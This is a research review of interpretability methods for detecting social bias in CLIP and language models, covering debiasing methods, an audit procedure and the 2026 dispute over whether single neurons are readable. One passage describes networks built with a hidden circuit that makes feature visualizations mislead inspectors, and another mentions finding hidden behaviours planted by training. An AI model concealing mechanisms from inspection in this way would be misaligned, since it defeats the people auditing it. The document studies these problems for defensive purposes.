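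Researchers have also traced in the other direction, from features back to the data. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. They found features for themes such as gender, marriage and class, with more in later layers (4 in the first layer, 147 in the seventh). On average, the features detected their themes weakly, and readers of Jane Austen would have expected these themes. The method would be more useful for a collection that nobody could read in full.

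### Pictures that CLIP matches with a phrase

One search that uses the inside of CLIP works much like feature visualization, but aims at a phrase instead of a unit. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, adjust an image to maximize

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + R(x)

Here x is the image, p the phrase, and V and T are CLIP's image and text networks. As in feature visualization, A alters the image at random before each step and R favours smooth images. After 3,400 steps, the image shows something that CLIP matches closely with the phrase.

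The team generated 100 images for "A successful student in university" and had a second CLIP model classify each as "man" or "woman". It labeled 98 as men. For a nurse on a pediatric ward, it labeled all 100 as women. When the prompt included a gender, the images nearly always matched it.

Other prompts suggest a simpler cause for this result than a stereotype about success. CLIP seems to treat a person of unstated gender as a man unless the phrase suggests a woman. "A person with a high-paying job" gave 96 men and "A person with a low-paying job" gave 97. The second CLIP model, which judged the images, probably has a similar default, so it may label a vague, dreamlike figure "man".

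Kazemi and colleagues used nine celebrities' names as prompts to generate images, then ran the images through an automatic filter for sexually explicit material. For OpenAI's model, the filter flagged an average of 66 in 100 images for the five women and 14 in 100 for the four men. The women's average was 17 for a model with the same design trained on LAION-2B and 37 for one trained on LAION-400M. Since the models share a design, these differences probably come from the training data. Even the prompt "A beautiful landscape" produced flagged images in each of three attempts.

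No face test would have found this, because the harm lies in what CLIP associates with a name, and the test pictures come without names. But Kazemi and colleagues caution that an association found by running CLIP as an image generator may not appear in its ordinary use. The optimization also searches for the image with the strongest match, which may look nothing like the photographs a product would receive.

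### Searching units and switching features off

Inverting a phrase doesn't show which units produce the association. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a tool that uses a separate multimodal model to represent each unit as a vector, which makes the units searchable. The tool also connects the units with the data and with the network's predictions, and no person has to inspect the units one by one. An auditor could search for the units nearest to "terrorism" and "Islam", or compare a model's units before and after further training.

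One vector per unit is a coarse summary. If the vector is the average of a unit's examples and the unit responds equally to two unrelated concepts, the vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each. But if only one example in ten shows the second concept, the cosine with that concept drops to 0.11, and a search for it would probably miss the unit. The separate model can also add its own associations, as CLIP can when it labels units for another network.

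DebiasLens combines a search with a remedy. It is the method of An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, who trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image network, using faces without group labels. They did the same for the text network, using captions. They then used labelled pictures to pick the features to remove, in three steps:

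1. For each group, such as women, list the features that are active on at least 90% of the group's examples.
2. Cross out any feature that is also on another group's list.
3. Of those left, choose the feature with the highest average activation in the group.

The method sets the chosen features to zero, rebuilds the vector from the rest, and blends the result with the original vector:

v′ = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

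Here v is the original vector, v̂ is the rebuilt one and α sets the strength, which was 0.6 in the main tests. The second step is loose enough that a feature active on 91% of the women and 89% of the men would count as a feature for women.

The table gives the average gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 faces for ViT-B/16, the smaller of the two CLIP models that An and colleagues tested.

| Captions about | Unaltered CLIP | Image features off | Text features off |
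|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.071 |
| Occupations | 0.335 | 0.215 | 0.162 |
| Activities | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| Stereotypes | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.081 |

With two equal groups, a skew of 0.335 means that one gender makes up about 70% of the faces, and 0.162 means about 59%. These are large reductions. SANER reached 0.145 on occupations by erasing gender from CLIP's text embeddings, so a developer can get a similar effect without finding the features. In the larger ViT-L/14@336, switching off the text features increased the skew for activities from 0.232 to 0.269.

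The price in accuracy rises steeply with α. An and colleagues measured it on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognized categories. When they altered the image network, accuracy was 97.5% at α = 0.6, 88.6% at 0.8 and 59.1% at 1.0, compared with 99.5% when α was 0. Falling from 99.5% to 97.5% on ten easy categories means five times as many errors, and harder categories might suffer more. (At α = 0 the formula leaves the vector unchanged, yet the reported skew there is 0.188 for the image network and 0.167 for the text network, instead of the 0.219 measured for plain CLIP. Something else must differ between the set-ups.)

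The most important result comes from a control experiment on ViT-B/16's image network, in which An and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features instead of the selected ones, with α at 0.6. Gender skew was almost the same with random features off (0.141) as with the gender features off (0.139). Most of the improvement seems to come from blending in the rebuilt vector, whichever features the researchers remove. The autoencoder was trained only on faces, and its reconstruction may lose some of the detail that produces the skew.

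The age and race features did better in the same control. Switching off the age features reduced age skew to 0.832, compared with 0.958 when random features were switched off. Switching off the race features reduced racial skew to 0.558, compared with 0.610 for random features. In the text network, too, the gender features affected gender skew but had little effect on other kinds of skew.

The method reduced by 40 to 50% the share of prompts on which InternVL2, a vision-language model, answered "yes" at different rates for men and women. An and colleagues report that average general performance fell by 4 to 10 points, which they call a small drop.

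### Damage from adjusting a model

Reducing one bias can increase another. When An and colleagues used only the rebuilt vector (α = 1), switching off the age features raised racial skew to 0.630, compared with 0.576 when they switched off random features.

Hamidieh and colleagues saw something similar in DebiasCLIP, a model adjusted to reduce gender bias. Of the four models they tested, it had the least gender bias and the most racial bias, and it associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" even more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP did. The adjustment may not have caused the differences from OpenAI's CLIP, because DebiasCLIP derives from ViT-B/16 and the OpenAI model tested was ViT-B/32, so the two could have differed to begin with.

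Adjusting a model can trade one harm for another even when the adjustment involves no concept. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, and *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports the effect of changing the distance between them on the FairFace test with the crime-related and non-human labels, using ViT-B/32. Increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the offensive labels for every race, and top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.0008. But crime-related mistakes increased when the gap was too small and non-human ones increased when it was too large, so a developer who tracked only the crime labels might have kept widening the gap.

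Research on language models provides similar evidence. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, tests whether raising or lowering features can reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet's written answers. According to the summary in *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the team adjusted 29 features related to social biases, and the changes sometimes affected more than their target. Adjusting a neutrality feature lowered bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text.

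*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes sample answers that show the kind of output the team was trying to shift. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model refers to the nurse as "she" in three of its first four sentences and "he" in the other. Steering a feature for awareness of gender bias might change that ratio, but the developer has to judge whether a different ratio would be better.

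*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports side effects of steering in a small model, Phi-3 Mini. Steering features to make the model refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. Something other than refusals caused the drop in reasoning, since the model refused none of the test questions.

Some results are more favourable. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes steering along directions learned from 300 labelled examples for each of eight kinds of bias, and reports that this reduces bias effectively. Another positive result comes from SHIFT, which removes gender-related sparse features from a classifier trained on biased biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test is too simple to prove much, because features for particular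 words might be enough to pass it. This shortcut isn't available with images, because pixels don't correspond to particular words.

### Which method found which harm

The best support for OpenAI's hope of finding harmful associations by looking inside a model is the terrorism unit in CLIP. In 2021 the company's output tests offered CLIP the labels "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and it gave them to Middle Eastern faces less often than to white ones. These tests alone gave little reason to worry about Middle Eastern people in particular. That same year, examining CLIP's units pointed to the word "terrorism". When Hamidieh and colleagues later put "terrorist" in a caption, they found one of the strongest associations in their study.

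This is limited evidence, because the tests covered different models, and RN50x4, the one with the unit, was not among those that Hamidieh and colleagues examined. They also found the association without any knowledge of units, by using a longer list of words. Stereotypes about Muslims and terrorism are well known, so a careful tester in 2021 could have thought of the word without searching inside the model, though the search did provide a reason to add it to the list.

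OpenAI did not need to find unit 1257, which responds to dark-skinned people and gorillas, to test the model's outputs for this association, because it had already included "gorilla" among the test's labels. The test also gave an error rate for each group, which the unit could not.

By searching inside CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues predicted errors that few testers would have thought of, such as mistaking a cat for a dog when an elephant is in the picture, but none of these errors were about people. The link between Russia and Pepe the Frog would be a social example, but Goh and colleagues did not show that it changes any caption. None of these studies found a harmful social association inside a model, confirmed that it affects the output, and showed that a good output test had missed it.

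Output tests have found associations that are missing from the catalogue of CLIP units. For example, more than half of the 100 faces that OpenCLIP matched with "homemaker" were of Indian women. This association combines race, gender and occupation, and it may not correspond to any single unit.

The opposite error is to find an internal link that turns out not to matter. It is harder to document because researchers seldom publish such cases, but the gender features in DebiasLens are a near example. They were active on almost all the faces of one gender, yet removing them from the image network reduced gender skew no more than removing random features did. An auditor who counted them as evidence of a gender-biased ranking would have overestimated their contribution to it.

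Ramos and colleagues found a similar gap between CLIP and the models built on it. They connected each of ten CLIP models of similar accuracy to the same frozen language model, training only the connecting layer. They then compared the bias of each original CLIP with the bias of the finished model when it wrote captions and answered questions. The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

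Their explanation is that training makes the models more alike, because the connecting layer has to produce vectors that suit the same language model. The average similarity among the ten models rose from 0.940 to 0.994. With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also measured general disparities by gender and skin tone, not specific links such as the one with terrorism. Still, it suggests that testing only the CLIP inside a product isn't enough to clear or condemn the product.

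Ramos and colleagues also found that a model's bias ranking can change sharply with the choice of pictures. They divided a collection into groups of similar images and measured the models' bias on each group. Of the 29 models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

### An audit in five steps

A developer who has the model's weights can combine tests of its outputs with searches inside it. For example, a company could use both before releasing a CLIP-type model for sorting photographs.

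1. **List the candidates.** The auditors search the units and sparse features for religion, ethnicity, disability and other sensitive subjects, and look at moderate activations as well as the strongest. One unit responds to both headscarves and scenes of violence. They add words from existing bias lists, since a link spread over many units would not show up in the search.
2. **Test the candidates on balanced pictures.** The auditors collect 1,000 photographs of women in headscarves and 1,000 of women without them, matched for age, setting and lighting. Edited copies of the same photographs would be better still. If the unit responds equally to both sets, the apparent link came from something else in the original pictures.
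3. **Measure the output.** They fix the list of captions in advance, including harmless ones, and use the product's real cut-off. The model picks "a dangerous person" for 12% of the women in headscarves and 4% of the others. With 1,000 pictures in each set, the standard error of this 8-point gap is about 1.2 points. With 100 in each, it would be 3.8 points, and the gap could almost be chance.
4. **Intervene, with a control.** Replacing the unit's activation with its average lowers the 12% to 5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen units of similar activity leaves it between 11% and 12%, so the unit carries most of the link. If the random units had lowered it just as far, as in DebiasLens's test of gender features, the auditors would have to look for another explanation. If neither had changed it, they would still have a bias to fix, by retraining or by some method that doesn't depend on the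 unit.
5. **Check for damage.** The auditors repeat the third step for every other group and measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, including whether the model can still recognize a headscarf. They then test the finished product, since bias in CLIP is a poor guide to bias in a system built on it. If the rate for men with beards has risen from 4% to 9%, the intervention has moved the harm to other people, and the model isn't ready.

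## Whether single neurons can be trusted: objections since 2021 and the dispute of October 2026

The first step of that audit, searching the units for sensitive subjects, depends on knowing what each unit responds to. Researchers usually infer this from dataset examples or feature visualization, and critics have questioned both since 2021. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the pictures for CLIP's Trump unit, argued that most units are readable, and that he and his colleagues had misread the examples that suggested otherwise.

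### Strongest examples that change with the collection

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi, who had led the 2016 study of gender in word vectors, and new colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran sentences from several text collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at which sentences activated each unit most strongly. A unit's top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection shared a different theme or none. The same happened with combinations of units.

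They gave two reasons. The first is the geometry of BERT's internal vectors, and the second is that any collection covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write, so the strongest examples in it may share a theme because the collection offers little else. For example, a unit in an image network that responds to V shapes would look like a detector of cats' faces if it were tested on photographs of pets, and like a detector of bonnets and grilles if it were tested on a car dealer's catalogue.

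This can also make concepts look linked when they aren't. If most headscarves in a collection of news photographs appear in reports from war zones, a unit that responds only to headscarves will have top images full of rubble and soldiers. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every hypothesis about a unit on more than one dataset.

### Optimized images that mislead

Feature visualization was supposed to help here, since an optimized image doesn't depend on what a collection contains. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks that produce misleading visualizations by adding a small circuit that can tell an optimized image from a photograph. For photographs, the circuit passes on the original unit's activation, so the network behaves normally. For optimized images, it passes on a different signal, so the optimization produces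 a pattern the researchers chose, unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

Nobody suspects OpenAI of hiding such a circuit in CLIP, so this part shows only that the method can fail completely without anyone noticing. The second part matters more for ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that an unmanipulated classifier processes optimized images and photographs along very different paths, even when both end up activating the same unit. They also proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

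A unit's optimized image is therefore weak evidence about its response to photographs. The swastikas in the visualization of CLIP's Hitler unit are stronger evidence, because the unit's dataset examples also contain Nazi symbols.

### Asking people to predict a unit

A third line of work measures readability by having people make predictions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants images that strongly activate a unit and images that activate it least, then asked them which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

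The team collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine models, including CLIP. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. No model had more predictable units than GoogLeNet, the 2014 classifier that Goh and colleagues had compared with CLIP, and some of the newest models had less predictable ones. In a 2024 follow-up, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic score, applied it to more than 70 million units, and found that models that classified better tended to have less readable units.

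The test measures whether people can predict a unit's responses, which doesn't quite show that the unit stands for one thing. A unit that responds to cats' faces and car fronts could score well, because a participant who sees both among the examples will recognize either in the new pair. The test also uses only the extremes of a unit's range, so it would miss the faces in CLIP's Africa unit, which were in the middle.

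Others have asked whether units are the right things to show people. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The leading components explained the network more completely than the leading units, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested units against dictionary features with human participants, and the features were easier to interpret, especially in deep layers.

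### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

All these objections concern whether researchers interpret a unit correctly. Goh and colleagues found a different problem in 2021. They could easily identify the subjects that some units responded to, but the combination made no sense. They called these units "conjoined", and the clearest case responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

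CLIP could learn to link Philadelphia and the Philippines because their names begin with the same letters and it trains on pictures of words as well as pictures of places. Early in training, when the network has learned little, a unit that responds to "phil" in an image may already help it find the right caption. If the unit's activation also helps with photographs that often come with those captions, training will strengthen its response to them too. The finished unit could then respond to a street in Philadelphia and a beach in the Philippines without any text in either picture, and someone who saw only those photographs would wonder what connects the two places.

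A link between two concepts can therefore come from what captions report about the world, from what caption writers believe, or from a coincidence of spelling that the network never unlearned. New captions might correct a false belief but would do little about a coincidence of spelling. The origin matters less to the person in the photograph, since a match between a Filipino woman's portrait and captions about American football would be just as wrong if CLIP made it because of spelling.

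Language models contain the same kind of link. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is involved in answering questions about a password-cracking program and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit's effect on the output explains the pair, because in both cases it adds the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Someone who saw only the inputs might suspect that the model associates Christianity with hacking. An automatic description of what activates the unit didn't mention the name.

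### The cat-and-car unit as a V-shape detector

Cammarata thinks that histories of this kind explain most units that seem to mix unrelated things. He made the argument on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that he calls a working hypothesis. He co-wrote the 2021 study of CLIP and traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of it. He now works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Goodfire gains if customers believe that networks can be read, but Cammarata is also retracting conclusions that he helped to make famous.

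The most famous example is the unit in Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The team had concluded from its feature visualizations that it detected two different things. When Cammarata returned to the images and asked what single thing they might show, he saw a V shape. According to IBTimes UK, the unit also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are better evidence that the unit detects one thing than the new label is, because a V-shape detector should respond to a pool table in perspective, and there is no reason to expect that of a cat-and-car unit.

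Cammarata reports more than a hundred units in Inception v1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He also revisits the circuit that he and Chris Olah presented in 2020 as an example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to be spread over several dog units so that later layers could recover it. He now finds that no later unit uses that combination. It was the only such circuit they had seen, and he knows of no other published example.

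He proposes *recursive generalization* in place of superposition. A unit starts by detecting one pattern, and as training continues it extends to nearby patterns, then to patterns near those. One unit in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last patterns look unrelated. The Philadelphia unit fits this account well.

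Another case first looked like a true accident. A unit in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random strings of characters from web addresses and on some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the strings and found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali led to the same letters.

Almost no units in the late layers of Inception v1 had been interpretable, which he blames on the network's design and the weak tools of the time. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and number of units, he finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A unit that covers many kinds of car in a small network splits into units for particular cars in a large one.

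This is hard to reconcile with the human tests of 2023. Zimmermann and colleagues agree that size alone doesn't help, but their nine models included designs much newer than GoogLeNet, and those were no easier to predict. The difference may come from who was judging. Participants had a page of examples and a few seconds, while Cammarata had months, better tools and a reason to look for a unifying idea. A V shape is hard to see in a grid of cats and cars until somebody mentions it. But a patient expert can also find a unifying idea where none exists. As with the pool table, the way to check is to predict the unit's response to something new and then measure it.

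### What counts as one job

The figure that drew the most attention comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a unit's activation. The CLIP units in the 2021 study, which use ReLU, pass on only positive values. Units in models such as Qwen compute

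activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and then add the activation times a fixed vector w to the information that passes to the next layer. Here x is the unit's input, and g and u are two lists of learned weights. The first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is 2.86 × 2 = 5.7, and if u · x is −2 it is −5.7, which pushes the next layer in the opposite direction. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about 0.3 in size. Since both signs can carry a strong signal, the audit judged them separately. A unit that responds positively to Paris and negatively to tax law would count as two tidy poles.

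The larger question is what counts as one job. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether, for instance, the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. His example is a Trump neuron that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. He treats these as related to Trump, and the neuron as having a clear subject.

That definition suits someone checking whether units are random mixtures, but it is of little use for finding bias, because the offshoots are the very links being sought. A unit that responds to a politician and a hat counts as having one job, and by the same reasoning so might a unit that responds to terrorism and Islam. The units that most worried OpenAI in 2021 could easily pass this audit.

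Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older language model. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, points out that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement, since the models and the criteria both changed. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now judges that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled units in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The margin of error is about four points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%, although a more generous definition of "interpretable" could explain some of it.

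### Replies from the field

OpenAI employees gave the essay some of its warmest praise, and one predicted that people would remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning unit too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

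Nanda's other objection, which would apply even if every label were right, is that understanding some of what a unit does is much easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example in which a unit for pointed objects and a unit for socks, when they fire together, form part of a plan to take over the world, though neither label would suggest this.

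*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Cammarata could accept Hilton's figure, because his own claim is about how readable units are when someone examines them, and few people have examined many.

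Other work supports part of his case. Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced computations in language models through ordinary units and needed no more units than sparse autoencoder features. Transcoders, which Yang and colleagues used to trace circuits in Gemma, also depend on units more than their users assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features just track one unit. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, but many capture interpretable concepts that no single unit does. This last finding fits the San Francisco example in CLIP and counts against relying on units alone.

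Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects concepts to overlap in the vector passed between layers, where space is limited, but not in the MLP neurons. If this also holds for networks like CLIP, two concepts could end up close together in an embedding by accident even though no neuron mixes them.

### The technical paper

Several sceptics had asked people to wait for the technical companion, which appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this model contains many groups of units, called experts, and only a few experts work on each token.

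They first set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass, which raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier units drive each unit and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The team concedes that some are genuinely polysemantic.

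One of the units in the paper responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The link could come from spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", or from the weather, since Colorado has tornadoes. The same question arose with Philadelphia, and this unit's subjects are just as easy to identify.

Finally, research agents wrote a description of each unit, and another model used it to distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text, with 95% accuracy. This does test the description, but an incomplete description can easily pass. Suppose that, of 100 passages that activate a unit, 95 concern Islam and 5 concern terrorism, and that the description mentions only Islam. On those passages and 100 random ones, a judge who follows the description perfectly will be right 195 times out of 200, or 97.5%.

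The agents could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is feature visualization with text instead of images, and the doubts that Geirhos and colleagues raised about images may apply to it too, since a model may process such text differently from text that people write.

In the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the sparsity figures come from one model. The study behind the post covered 23 open models and measured how many units each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many units per token. Larger models may have clearer units and still be more work to understand.

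Loss is also an average over ordinary text. If a model's loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If a harmful association matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it adds 5 to the loss there, the average rises by 0.0005. That is less than a hundredth of the permitted rise, so nobody could tell from the average whether the discarded activations had contained the association. A second post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), makes a related point about prompts. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations unlike the training data, and success on familiar text is little evidence about those situations.

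Shone and Dunlap examined what units contribute as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also tested safety applications, where units identified harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

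None of the headline results in Cammarata's essay or the technical paper concerns a network that processes pictures and words together. The essay covers vision models and language models in separate parts and mentions CLIP as the place where the idea began. The technical paper's tests use text. Nobody in this dispute has repeated the 2021 audit of CLIP with the new tools, although that audit judged only 50 units and CLIP's weights are public.

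### What each side's account means for a link

If Cammarata is right, a unit's response to two concepts is stronger evidence of a link between them than it seemed. Unit 1257 responds to dark-skinned people and gorillas, and one possible explanation was that CLIP had put two unrelated concepts in the same unit. Recursive generalization would rule out that explanation for most units, so researchers would need to find what led from one concept to the other. The same would apply to terrorism and Islam, where spelling can't be the reason and the most likely source is image captions.

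It would be useful to know how such a unit developed. Cammarata tracks how units develop during training, and researchers could do the same with an open copy of CLIP, whose training captions they can search. If the unit responded to bombings first and to mosques only later, they could look for the captions that linked the two. They would still have to change the unit to learn whether the link affects any output.

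If Nanda and the other critics are right, an acceptable label doesn't show that a unit is harmless. "Terrorism" may accurately describe nine tenths of what a unit does but leave out the tenth that concerns a religion, or the harm may arise only when the unit fires together with others, as with the Russian units and Pepe the Frog. A developer would then learn little about the model from a search that finds no harmful unit, and would still need to test a harmful-looking unit on matched photographs to determine what it responds to.
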